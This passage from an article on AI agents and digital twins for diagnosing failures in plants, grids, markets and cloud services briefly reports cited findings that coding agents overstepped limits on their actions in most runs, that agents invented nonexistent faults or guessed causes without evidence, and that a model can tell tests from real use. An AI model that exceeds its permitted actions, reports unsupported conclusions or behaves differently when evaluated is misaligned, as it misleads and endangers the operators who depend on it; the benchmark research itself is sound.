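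One reason may be that the agent in the OpenRCA study often did not examine all the available files and tended to choose the first anomaly it found. Crews in simulators fixate in a similar way. A program does not get tired, but if it stops looking once it has a plausible answer, it will miss a second fault just as a tired person would. Designers could require an agent to check that its explanation covers every abnormal reading before it finishes. This check would take time and would sometimes lead the agent to investigate harmless oddities, so it would work best in systems with slack.

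### Right answers without evidence

A correct diagnosis can be a lucky guess. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models on replayed failures in two demonstration systems, an online shop and a train ticket service. The best models were right about 78 percent of the time on the shop and 68 percent on the ticket service. The study also identified the evidence an investigator would need to confirm each cause. OpenAI's GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting all of this evidence in 33.1 percent of cases on the shop and 29.4 percent on the ticket service.

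*DataTrace* (2026) calls such results lucky guesses and cites similar findings from a later version of OpenRCA. Guesses can still be useful, because some causes are much more common than others and an experienced engineer often suspects the right one immediately. But guessing based on how common a cause is works least reliably for a rare combination of causes. A score that counts correct guesses will therefore overstate how well an agent would do when the cause is new.

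Agents also report faults that do not exist. Fu and colleagues cite ORCA-bench, which mixes 884 incidents with 195 cases in which nothing is wrong. The weakest model in that test invented an implausible cause in 40 percent of its reports. Most benchmarks include no healthy systems, so they cannot measure how often agents report nonexistent faults, even though real plants are healthy nearly all the time.

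A confident wrong answer can be worse than no answer. *Diviner* (2026), which describes an agent for large computer networks, makes the point that an agent with no answer leaves the engineer investigating, while a plausible but unsupported one can divert attention and delay the repair. A calculation with invented numbers shows when this matters. Suppose a crew working alone always finds a fault in 30 minutes. An agent is right 70 percent of the time, and the crew then finishes in 5 minutes. When it is wrong, the crew wastes 20 minutes on its answer before starting again, and finishes in 50. The average time with the agent is

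0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 50 = 18.5 minutes

This average is much better than 30 minutes. If the damage becomes irreversible after an hour, the agent only helps. If it becomes irreversible after 40 minutes, the crew alone always succeeds, but the crew with the agent fails three times in ten. An agent that improves the average can therefore make a tightly coupled system more dangerous.

The result changes if the crew can spot a bad answer after only 5 minutes, because they then finish in 35 minutes and never miss the 40-minute limit. To help them, *JustDiag!* (2026) proposes that the agent keep a record of the evidence for each explanation, the alternatives it considered, any contradictions that remain, and whether it stopped because it had solved the case or because it could not. Engineers will benefit only if they have time to read the record.

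### From the right diagnosis to the wrong action

Knowing the cause of an incident does not guarantee a safe response. Fu and colleagues cite R2Act, a test in which between 39.5 and 62 percent of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid recovery action. In DBA-Bench, which uses running databases, human administrators safely repaired 93.4 percent of the problems, while the best automated system repaired 17.9 percent.

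In another study that Fu and colleagues cite, coding agents given vague instructions overstepped a limit on their actions in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of runs. Incident-Arena therefore fails any repair that reaches outside the agent's permitted area or damages protected data. It also restarts the repaired service, or triggers the fault again, to check whether the repair lasts.

This strictness is justified because agents that companies have put into service have caused outages. It also makes a score of 64.3 percent more meaningful than a higher score on a test that only checks whether the alert cleared. Even so, the best agent failed in about one trial in three, though it had up to an hour and did not have to detect the problem itself, and a plant's owner would not let an operator with that record work unsupervised.

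### An agent that can only propose

Vyas, Gill and colleagues describe one way to use an agent that is often right but not reliable. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), the language model has no power to act. It works like this:

1. A separate program detects a fault and describes it.
2. The agent looks up the relevant equipment, limits and procedures in a database about the plant.
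3. It proposes an action in a fixed format.
4. A separate checking program, the validator, accepts or rejects the proposal.
5. If the validator rejects it, the agent receives the reason and tries again.
6. When the agent runs out of attempts, a conventional safety system takes over.

Ordinary controllers keep running the pumps and valves throughout. Vyas and colleagues describe two kinds of validator, one of which is symbolic and compares an agent's proposal with a list of the plant's equipment and permitted states. In their example of a mixing plant with several tanks, a failed main pump blocks the usual route, so an agent should switch to a bypass pump. If only a sensor is faulty, the main route still works and switching would be an overreaction. The symbolic validator can catch an agent that names a nonexistent pump or chooses a route the fault has blocked.

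A simulation-based validator tries the proposed action on a digital twin, a computer model of that particular plant, and checks whether the plant stays within its limits. Vyas and colleagues use the example of a chemical reactor whose cooling surfaces are slowly getting dirty. An agent might propose a lower temperature that is a valid setting, but the simulation would show that the reactor cannot reach it because the cooling valve is already fully open. Given this result, the agent could propose feeding in less material instead.

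Suppose that 10 percent of an agent's proposals are harmful, and that the validator rejects 95 percent of the harmful ones and 5 percent of the sound ones. These figures are also invented, because Vyas and colleagues report no performance results.

harmful and accepted: 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005
sound and accepted: 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855
harmful share of accepted actions: 0.005 ÷ 0.860 ≈ 0.6 percent

The validator reduced the harmful share from 10 percent to less than 1 percent, and engineers can test it separately from the language model. The two also need to fail in different ways. If the validator were another language model, it might accept the first one's mistakes.

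Time limits what these agents can do. If the model needs 15 seconds to make a proposal and the simulation takes 20, an operator with five minutes to respond to a leak has time for eight attempts. Vyas and colleagues say that decisions that can wait tens of seconds can use a remotely hosted model, while faster decisions need a model on site, which is usually weaker. They rule out language models where the plant needs a reaction within milliseconds.

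Building the database about the plant is the biggest practical burden. Someone has to collect the piping diagrams, operating limits, automatic shutdown rules and known faults, put them into a common form, and have people check whatever affects safety. The database also needs live information, because drawings do not show which valves are closed on a given day.

The validator's most serious limit is that it can check proposals only against what its designers put into its model of the plant. If that model omits the fault, the validator might reject only 20 percent of the harmful proposals, and the harmful share of accepted actions would rise to 8.6 percent, nearly as high as without a validator. At Moerdijk, a simulation built on the chemistry accepted at the time would have approved the warm-up that led to the explosion.

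The validator also relies on the first program's description of the fault. If that program had reported a closed relief valve at Three Mile Island, a simulation that started from this assumption could have shown that cutting back the injection pumps was safe. As a partial remedy for actions that take effect slowly, Vyas and colleagues suggest continuing to compare the plant's actual behavior with the simulation's prediction. If the reactor had kept losing pressure when the simulation predicted a recovery, the mismatch would have shown that the assumption was wrong.

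### How new were the faults?

Past accidents are poor tests of whether an agent can understand a new one. Three Mile Island is among the most thoroughly described accidents in history, so a language model trained on public text will have learned about the stuck valve. If it correctly diagnosed a simulation of the accident, it might only have recognized the case. An agent can fairly use such knowledge, which would help real operators too, as the neglected warnings from Davis-Besse show. But the test would not reveal how the agent handles an accident without a known precedent.

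Testers can reduce the problem without removing it. Hwang and colleagues deleted every practice question that matched an exam question. They then looked for near matches, and leaving out 93 suspicious exam questions changed the best score only from 79.77 to 79.80 percent. This check covers only their own fine-tuning. The exams and question banks are public, so they may also have been in the model's original training data, though its score of 52 percent before fine-tuning suggests that it had not memorized much. Fu and colleagues put new faults into their systems and blocked the agents' access to sites that host the programs' code.

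Tests based on real failures can also leak the answer through hindsight. *Diviner* explains that reports written after an incident often mix what engineers knew at the time with what they learned later. A test of Three Mile Island that included the relief valve's true position would give the agent a key fact the crew did not have.

Agents may also behave differently if they recognize that they are in a test, as crews in simulators do. Fu and colleagues cite a finding that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling tests from real use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They wrote their instructions to avoid clues that the agent was being tested.

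Results from software probably overstate how well an agent would do in a power plant, because language models have learned from huge amounts of code and engineers' discussions of it. Hwang and colleagues point out that much of the writing about running reactors is private or hard to find. However, a plant's equipment changes much more slowly than a company's software, and it obeys physical laws that an agent could use to check instrument readings.

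The hardest problem is that someone has to invent an injected fault. Clark and colleagues wrote a description of each root cause in advance, so at least one person understood every problem before an agent saw it. For a normal accident, nobody does. Their software offers a way round this. It can apply its faults to services in 3,623 different ways, which makes about 6.6 million possible pairs:

3,623 × 3,622 ÷ 2 = 6,561,253

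A computer could choose pairs of faults at random. The testers would know which two faults they had introduced, so they could mark the diagnosis, but nobody would have worked out beforehand how the two would interact. In most pairs the faults would not affect each other, so testers would have to search for the few that produced something strange. Agents would still have the advantage of knowing each fault by itself. Clark and colleagues' 90 problems are a hand-checked selection, so the best available evidence on combinations is that agents tend to find part of the answer and stop.

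## Digital twins and predictive simulation

A computer can simulate a combination of faults that nobody yet understands. If a model of a plant contains the right physics, engineers can introduce two faults at once and see the effects, including ones they did not foresee. Simulation might therefore reveal some of the interactions that Perrow thought designers and operators would miss.

While a system is being designed or running normally, engineers can spend days or months of computing time simulating it to search for dangerous interactions. During a failure, an operator can use a model to work out what has gone wrong and what each possible response would lead to. This second use requires a digital twin, because the simulation has to start from the present state of that particular plant and finish before the events it predicts would happen.

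### How a twin keeps up with its plant

Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*, describe a twin of a research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. They reserve the term for a model that exchanges data with the plant in both directions, though many people use it for any model that live readings keep up to date. About once a second, the twin goes through a cycle:

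1. The model starts from its latest estimate of the plant's state and predicts the next readings.
2. The twin compares the prediction with the actual readings.
3. It moves its estimate part of the way towards the readings.

A standard method for the third step is the Kalman filter. For a single measured quantity, it works like this:

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

K depends on how reliable the sensor is compared with the model. If the model predicts 300 degrees, the thermometer reads 304 and K is 0.25, the new estimate is 301. The filter also corrects its estimates of quantities that have no sensor, because the model links them to quantities that do. The Purdue filter uses the reactor's readings to estimate how many atoms in the core are about to release neutrons, which affects how the power will change. If the readings stop, the filter uses the model's predictions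 alone.

The operator answers a "what if" question by copying the current estimate, changing something in the copy and running it forward. At Three Mile Island, the crew could have compared one copy with the block valve closed and another with it open.

One problem is that detailed simulations are slow. At Purdue, one simulation typically takes two hours and another takes 8.6 hours, even on a computing cluster. Theos and colleagues therefore ran about 2,500 neutron simulations in advance and trained a program, called a surrogate model, to reproduce the results. It produces a result in less than a second.

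### Testing explanations by simulation

The idea is older than the name. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of Michigan built a program called Rx that diagnosed reactor accidents by simulating them. Hassberger and Lee (1989), in *A Simulation-Based Expert System for Nuclear Power Plant Diagnostics*, describe the method:

1. Rules search the plant's data for patterns typical of known failures and propose possible explanations.
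2. For each explanation, the program simulates the plant with that component broken.
3. A filter adjusts key numbers in the model, to bring the simulation as close as it can to the real data.
4. The program compares the results and chooses among the explanations.

A numerical simulation can calculate the net result of two opposing effects, which qualitative models such as the one in CATALisp cannot do.

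Hassberger and Lee ran their prototype on data from the Three Mile Island accident and presented its diagnosis. The project's final report, *Simulation-based expert system for nuclear reactor diagnostics*, also uses the accident to test the method's validity. But one accident cannot give a success rate, and the developers were already familiar with this one. A 1986 progress report, *Simulation-based expert system for nuclear reactor control and diagnostics*, shows that they had chosen a loss of feedwater with a stuck-open relief valve to demonstrate their first models. The test is therefore evidence that simulation can sort through explanations once somebody has thought of them. In 1978, before the accident, the same program would have needed a rule that suggested the stuck valve and a model in which water could boil outside the pressurizer.

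With faster computers, a program could rely less on rules, because it could simulate every known component failure instead of only those suggested by a pattern. How well that would work depends on how accurate the simulations are.

### How accurate recent reactor twins are

Theos and colleagues ran their twin while the reactor twice went from zero to 10 percent power, then up to 65 percent and back to zero. The predicted power differed from the measured power by 9.2 percent on average. They attribute the difference mainly to imperfect calibration of the control rods' effects, and to errors that pass from one part of the twin to the next.

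The surrogate made the twin fast enough, but it also more than doubled the average error. Theos and colleagues measured the neutrons at the edge of the core with more than 60 gold foils. The detailed simulation differed from these measurements by 6.75 percent on average, and the surrogate by 17.81 percent.

The twin has no surrogate model for heat, so its heat simulation takes about 100 seconds and restarts if the operator does anything before it finishes. An operator who changed a setting every minute would never see a finished heat forecast.

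Researchers at Texas A&M University have built digital twins of a test rig in which electric heaters and three loops of water stand in for a small reactor. The first, described in *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, forecast temperatures over the next 10 seconds with a typical error of 1.42°C. It could simulate almost six minutes in 0.57 seconds, and a dashboard showed the current temperatures beside the predicted ones.

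In the paper's demonstration of this feature, the twin predicted an electrical output of 1,096 watts when the true figure was 1,889, an error of 42 percent. Its temperature predictions were mostly 2 to 4 degrees too low. The paper calls this underprediction a conservative bias that adds to safety, but an operator trying to avoid overheating would be safer with temperature predictions that were too high.

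*Graph Neural ODE Digital Twins for Control-Oriented Reactor Thermal-Hydraulic Forecasting* (Almukhametov, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer twin of the same rig. It tracks temperatures at 17 points, five of which have no sensor. The table gives its average error in degrees Celsius on simulated changes in power and flow.

| Seconds ahead | 10 | 60 | 120 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points with sensors | 0.17 | 1.20 | 1.90 | 3.66 |
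| Points without sensors | 0.54 | 0.91 | 1.29 | 2.18 |

An error of 2.18°C is about 4°F, and a leak can shrink a reactor's subcooling margin, the gap between the water's temperature and its boiling point, to about 5°F. A reactor twin with the same error could easily be wrong about whether the water was boiling.

The twin partly makes up for this with speed. It can run 64 versions of the next five minutes, each with slightly different starting conditions, in about eight seconds. If 60 of them show boiling, the operator has a useful warning even though no single run is exact. But the spread of results accounts only for errors in the instruments and controls, not for mistakes in the model.

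Almukhametov and colleagues trained their digital twin mostly on a physics simulation, which diverges from the real rig at high power because it omits some of the mixing in the heating chamber and some of the heat loss. They then adjusted the twin using 30 five-minute recordings from the rig. The adjusted twin matched a further recording well, but nobody could check its predictions at the five points that had no sensors.

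The training data also kept changes in power and flow at least 20 seconds apart, because operators of commercial plants are supposed to change one thing at a time. Failures can cause changes much closer together, and several large ones occurred in the first eight seconds at Three Mile Island. All the errors above come from normal operation or deliberate changes, so they are weak evidence of how well these twins would predict an accident.

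### Simulating every loss on the power grid

Electricity grid operators already use predictive simulation. A program called a state estimator combines thousands of readings, some wrong or missing, into a consistent picture of the grid's voltages and power flows. Contingency analysis then removes one line, transformer or generator at a time from the model and calculates whether the rest could carry the load. If a loss would overload something, operators change the output of power stations in advance. They aim to keep enough slack in the grid for it to survive the loss of any one element.

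Checking more than one loss at a time soon becomes expensive. Suppose a grid has 10,000 elements and each case takes 10 milliseconds.

| Elements lost together | Cases | Time on one processor | Time on 1,000 processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10,000 | 100 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Two | 49,995,000 | 5.8 days | 8.3 minutes |
| Three | about 167 billion | 53 years | 19 days |

Operators therefore screen the pairs. When a line fails, its power moves to the other lines in nearly fixed proportions, which a computer can work out in advance. The computer then uses simple arithmetic to roughly estimate the effect of losing each pair, and runs the full calculation only for pairs that look dangerous.

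In an invented example, lines A, B and C carry 400, 300 and 200 megawatts, and each can carry 500. If A fails, 40 percent of its power moves to B and 30 percent to C:

B: 300 + 0.4 × 400 = 460
C: 200 + 0.3 × 400 = 320

Both are within the limit. If B fails alone, 30 percent of its power moves to each of the others, and they carry 490 and 290. But if B fails after A, half of its 460 megawatts moves to C:

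C: 320 + 0.5 × 460 = 550

Each failure is harmless by itself, but together they overload the third line, so the program would mark the pair for a full calculation. Screening can miss pairs that cause other problems, such as voltage collapse, because the proportions describe only power flow. Engineers also add pairs of failures that a single event could easily cause, such as the loss of two lines that hang from the same towers.

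After a real failure, operators run the analysis again on the weakened grid and adjust the grid to survive the next loss. If the analysis is working and there is enough time between failures, they can handle a dangerous pair as two single failures.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada lost power. Two programs should have warned the operators, but neither was working.

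The first was the state estimator at the Midwest Independent System Operator, which monitored the grid across much of the region. According to EZ-pdh's *Systems Failure Anatomy of a Blackout*, it was ineffective from 12:15 to 16:04. The program had incomplete information about which lines were in service, so it could not produce a consistent picture. Someone corrected that error but forgot to switch the program's automatic cycle back on. Without a good estimate of the grid's current state, contingency analysis had no reliable starting point.

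The second was the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes a fault buried in four million lines of code. The company's operators received no new alarms after 14:14. According to the North American Electric Reliability Council's final report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), more than 90 minutes passed before they began to suspect the software.

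Three major lines in northern Ohio failed between 15:05 and 15:41, and FirstEnergy's operators began to suspect their alarms only after the last failure. The cascade that blacked out the region started shortly after 16:05, an hour after the first line failed. As at Three Mile Island, the operators had time to respond but did not know they needed it. Working contingency analysis would probably have warned them after the first failure that the grid could not withstand another.

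The two programs failed for unrelated reasons, and both failed without warning. A screen with no alarms looks the same whether the grid is healthy or the alarm software has stopped, so it was as ambiguous as the valve lamp at Three Mile Island. A test alarm every minute would have exposed the alarm software's failure almost immediately.

The Register reports that the official investigation mainly blamed FirstEnergy's poor communication, inadequate training and failure to trim trees near its lines, rather than the programs. A digital twin can help only a company that also keeps up with communication, training and maintenance.

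### Searching for sequences nobody planned

Contingency analysis simulates the loss of each component, one at a time, but an accident may depend on the order and timing of many small events, and nobody can list all the possible sequences. Adaptive stress testing uses a learning program to steer the simulation towards accidents. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

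In each simulated flight, the learning program chose random disturbances, such as small changes in how the pilots flew. It then received a score:

score = (a reward for a near-collision, or else minus the closest distance) + the sum of the logarithms of each step's probability

The first part steers the search towards flights where the aircraft nearly collide, and the second steers it towards likely sequences of events. A near-collision with a probability of one in a million adds −13.8 to the score and one with a probability of one in a billion adds −20.7, so the search keeps the more likely one. After thousands of flights, it returns the most likely path to a near-collision that it has found. The program does not need to know how ACAS X works internally, so engineers could test an AI operator in the same way.

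In 100 searches with three aircraft on converging paths, the program found 25 near-collisions. Some came from an interaction between the aircraft's warning systems. When ACAS X tells one aircraft to climb, it sends a message so that the other will not climb too. These messages coordinate two aircraft at a time. With three, one aircraft may receive conflicting messages from the others, and it normally stays level while they pass above and below. In rare cases all three receive conflicting messages. Each system then gives its pilot the same rate of climb, and the aircraft keep converging at the same height.

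Each exchange of messages worked as its designers intended, so this is the kind of interaction Perrow described. The search is good evidence that a program can find such interactions without help, but weaker evidence that it finds ones experts have missed, because the ACAS X team already knew about the problem.

Dynamic probabilistic risk assessment, a related method from nuclear engineering, runs a simulation of the plant that branches wherever a component might fail or an operator might act. In a traditional risk assessment, analysts draw a tree of possible events and fix their order in advance.

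The textbook case is a tank with a pump that fills it and a valve that drains it. When the level is high, the controller stops the pump and opens the valve, and when the level is low, it does the reverse. If the pump and valve both stick in their current positions while the level is high, the tank runs dry. If they stick while the level is low, it overflows. A tree with a single entry for "pump and valve both stuck" would not distinguish between these two accidents.

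The branches multiply quickly. A simulation that splits in two at 20 points produces about a million (2²⁰) runs, which would take about two years on one processor at one minute each. Analysts usually drop the least likely branches, but these may include the unusual combinations they most need to see.

Neither method can prove that a system is safe. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review, notes that stress testing gives no guarantee because it may not cover every scenario. When a search in the ACAS X study found no near-collision, nobody could tell whether none was possible or the program had missed one. The simulation also assumed error-free sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, so the search could not have found an accident that began with a faulty sensor.

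### Connections missing from the model

A simulation can reveal interactions its builders never thought of, but only between connections they included in the model. For example, a reactor simulation that lets water boil anywhere can show the pressurizer filling while the core empties.

In many of Perrow's cases, the failure spread along a path that an engineer would not include in a model. A model of the pumps and pipes on the *Dauntless Colocotronis* would have had no path from the cargo to the engines. A model of Three Mile Island that treated air and water as separate systems would have missed the leak that probably started the accident.

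The 2003 blackout also involved a missing connection, between power lines and trees. The three lines that failed that afternoon were carrying less power than their limits allowed, but they sagged into overgrown trees. Contingency analysis treats a line within its limit as safe, so even a working program would not have predicted the first failure.

Engineers can add many of these connections to the model. They can use building plans to list everything that a fire or flood in one room would disable, or lower a power line's limit if nobody has trimmed the trees below it. This takes a lot of work, and somebody has to update the model as the plant changes. Someone also has to suspect each connection first, which nobody did at Moerdijk.

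### When the twin and the plant disagree

The best reply to this objection is that a twin, like a water balance, can detect that something is wrong even if the model doesn't include the cause. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) cites a simple case in which a Kalman filter monitoring an incubator could detect that someone had left the lid open.

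Theos and colleagues use a statistical test for this. For one reading, the twin raises an alarm if

(reading − prediction)² ÷ normal variance of the difference > 3.84

Normal operation exceeds this limit about 5 percent of the time, so checking once a second would produce about 4,300 false alarms a day. Theos and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how often alarms occur over a period, to help operators tell a brief disturbance from a lasting one.

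At Three Mile Island, the falling pressure would probably have produced a lasting mismatch with a digital twin's predictions within minutes. At Moerdijk, the pressure of the unexpected gas might also have produced one, though perhaps too late.

Operators cannot tell from a mismatch between the twin and the plant's readings alone whether the fault is in the plant, a sensor or the model. Until they find out, they also have reason to distrust the twin's forecasts, since a model that is wrong about the present is likely to be wrong about the next ten minutes. In a novel accident, a twin may therefore be useful as an alarm but unreliable as a guide to what to do. The operators would have to fall back on methods that do not need a correct model of the fault, such as symptom-based procedures.

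A twin can also hide the mismatch, because its filter keeps correcting the estimate. Suppose a tank loses 2 gallons a minute through a leak that is not in the model, and the twin corrects its estimate once a minute. The gap between reading and prediction grows until each correction makes up for a minute's leak:

K × gap = 2, so gap = 2 ÷ K

A twin that follows its sensors more closely tracks the plant better but is worse at detecting the leak. If K is 0.5, the gap settles at 4 gallons, and with a normal variance of 4 the test gives 4² ÷ 4 = 4, which raises the alarm. If K is 0.8, the gap settles at 2.5 gallons, and the test gives 2.5² ÷ 4 = 1.6, which does not.

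Engineers can solve this problem by adding up the filter's corrections. In both cases the filter subtracts 2 gallons a minute from its estimate, or 120 gallons in an hour, and a healthy tank would not need steady corrections in one direction. Engineers have to do this before retraining the twin on recent data, because a twin trained on a leaking tank will include the leak in its predictions.

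## Automatic response in service: what incidents show

Engineers have decades of experience with automatic systems that act faster than people can follow. Hardly any of these systems are AI, but an AI operator would also act on a running system without waiting for a person. After the worst failures, investigators often reconstructed the sequence of events to the second.

### Where speed works

A reactor's trip system drops the control rods when readings cross a set limit, as it correctly did at Three Mile Island. In pressurized water reactors, electromagnets usually hold the rods up, so the rods also fall if the power fails. The system monitors the plant through several separate channels and trips the reactor only when enough of them show a reading past the limit, so one bad sensor can neither cause a trip nor prevent one.

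Airliners carry a collision avoidance system, the predecessor of ACAS X. It gets the heights of nearby aircraft directly from their radio transponders. If two aircraft are perhaps half a minute from colliding, it tells one pilot to climb and the other to descend.

Both systems have one narrow job and lead to a state that engineers know is safer: a reactor without a chain reaction, or two aircraft at different heights. Both are also largely independent of the equipment and people normally in charge, so they still work when those fail. Neither has to diagnose the problem, so the trip system can respond to a rise in pressure whatever caused it.

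An independent automatic system can cause trouble by contradicting human instructions. On 1 July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, an air traffic controller told a Russian airliner to descend, seconds before its collision avoidance system told the crew to climb. The crew followed the controller. A cargo jet was already descending on the advice of its own system, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people aboard. The automatic advice was right, but the rules were not clear enough on whether crews should follow it over a controller's instructions. Aviation authorities have since made clear that they should.

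### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and for shares. The blog Can Turtles Fly reproduces its summary in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

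Investors were already nervous about European government debt, and far fewer people than usual were offering to buy. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The program sold at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

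High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first batches. These firms avoid holding many contracts for long, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, and they accounted for a third of all trading. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

In an invented example, traders exchange 20,000 contracts in a minute and the program sells 1,800 in the next. If the high-frequency firms then pass contracts back and forth, tripling the volume to 60,000, the program sells 5,400, although no new buyer has appeared. Its selling adds to the volume, as do the trades of firms reacting to it.

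In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy fell to less than 1 percent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 percent.

At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange, said a fall of 12.75 points in about half a second had triggered it. IFM (2011) explains that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause but could not complete a trade. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

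One recovery cannot prove that the pause caused it, since prices might have fallen far enough to attract buyers anyway. But the recovery did not depend on the big seller stopping, because the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while the price was rising quickly. The pause gave buyers time to come back. An advisory committee to the regulators also thought the pause had worked well, though FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the committee warned five seconds might be too short after major news.

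Pauses did harm in the market for individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell there had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far, and these systems stopped at about the same time. The firms' staff then had to work out whether the prices were real or a data error, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms withdrew or traded less. With so few buyers and sellers left, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below the starting price, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

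Stopping was safe for a single firm, but many firms stopping together was part of the danger to the market. The exchange's pause worked differently because it stopped everyone in the same market at once, so nobody had to trade while others were withdrawing.

ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010) cites a Bloomberg estimate that the fall erased $862 billion from the value of US shares in 20 minutes. Most of that value returned, and the main indexes closed about 3 percent down. The New York Stock Exchange's public quotes for 1,665 securities were 5 to 20 seconds late, or more, but the regulators' staff did not think data delays were the main cause.

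Better diagnosis would have helped most before the sale began. The program treated volume as a sign that the market could absorb more contracts, much as the crew at Three Mile Island treated the pressurizer level as a sign of how much water the reactor held. In an earlier sale of similar size, the same fund company had accounted for price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. The company needed better settings and already knew how to choose them. After 2:45:13 nobody had time to diagnose the problem, and the trading pause worked without a diagnosis.

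### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a large US stockbroker. Its order router split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders to send to the market. To prepare for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange, a technician installed new code on the router's servers but missed one. According to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, nobody checked the work.

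The missed server still held old code that the new orders set off. That code had once counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when a parent order was complete. Knight had since moved the counting to another part of the software and never retested the old code, so the server kept sending child orders for customer orders that had already been filled.

According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes while handling 212 small orders. The trades, about 1,500 a second, covered over 397 million shares. City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013) reports that Knight was left with several billion dollars' worth of unwanted positions. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million, after it had merged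 with another firm.

Its staff tried to fix the problem during those 45 minutes. They wrongly guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the servers where it was working properly. This set off the old code there too and made the losses grow faster.

A correct diagnosis was possible beforehand. Regulators found that Knight had ignored dozens of error messages before the flood of orders began, according to stocksbrokers' *Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors* (2015), a copy of a news report. A program that read every message and compared the code on each server might well have found the missing update before the market opened. Current AI is good at this kind of search through dull records.

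But the company could also have stopped the accident without understanding it, by comparing the shares it traded with the shares its customers had ordered. Suppose each of the 212 orders was for 1,000 shares, which is generous for small customers. Together they wanted 212,000 shares, and Knight traded almost 1,900 times as many. If a separate program had cut the router off at ten times the amount ordered, the limit would have applied after 2.12 million shares:

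397 million shares ÷ 45 minutes ≈ 8.8 million shares a minute
2.12 million ÷ 8.8 million ≈ 0.24 minutes, or about 14 seconds

If the losses grew steadily, they would have reached about $2.5 million. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, mentions the need for controls that halt a system when the system itself behaves abnormally. Unlike a power plant, a broker's router can easily reach a safe state, because it can just stop sending orders.

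Knight's accident is the simplest of these cases. The error spread through the market to other traders, but the cause was in one company's software, and investigators easily explained it. Perrow would probably have called it a component failure accident. It shows how much damage a fast system can do before people understand even a fairly simple fault.

### The cloud failure of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Its large data center region in northern Virginia had problems from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 until 2:20 p.m. the next day. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how the database service DynamoDB became unreachable because its entry was blank in the address book that computers use to find it.

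AWS keeps this address book up to date automatically. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists the machines that should handle the traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. They run in separate places so that the service can survive the loss of one. With made-up plan numbers, the sequence went like this:

1. Enactor A picks up plan 100, checks that it is newer than the plan in force, and starts work. Unusual delays slow it down.
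2. The Planner meanwhile writes many newer plans, and Enactor B quickly applies plan 120 everywhere.
3. Enactor A reaches DynamoDB's main address and replaces plan 120 with plan 100. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and that check is now out of date.
4. Enactor B runs its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deletes plan 100, which is now in force.
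5. The main address has no machines behind it, and the deletion leaves the records in a state that keeps every Enactor from applying another plan.

Each step made sense on its own, including the clean-up. AWS had added copies of the Enactor for safety, and the failure came from an interaction between two of them. As in the tank calculation, part of the problem was that a program acted on old information.

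Engineers identified the address records as the source of the problem by 12:38 a.m., 50 minutes after it started. They had to repair the records by hand. At 1:15 a.m. a temporary fix restored some internal tools they needed for the rest of the recovery, and by 2:25 a.m. the records were complete again.

The failure then spread to the system that manages the physical servers on which customers run their programs. This system has to check in with each server every few minutes. The checks depended on DynamoDB, so while it was down, the system gradually lost its connections to the servers. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to reconnect to all of them at once. There were so many that the attempts expired before they finished, which led to more attempts. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began to limit the incoming work and restart parts of the system, and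 it had recovered by 5:28. This was a real case of the jam that Clark and colleagues built into SREGym, in which a system stays stuck after the trigger is gone.

The backlog also delayed the network settings for newly started servers. Other automatic programs that tested servers' health failed some that were only waiting for their settings, took them out of service, and put them back when the next test passed. The constant switching overloaded the testing programs, and an automatic safeguard then removed whole groups of machines. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned the safeguard off, which let the healthy machines back in and ended the connection errors.

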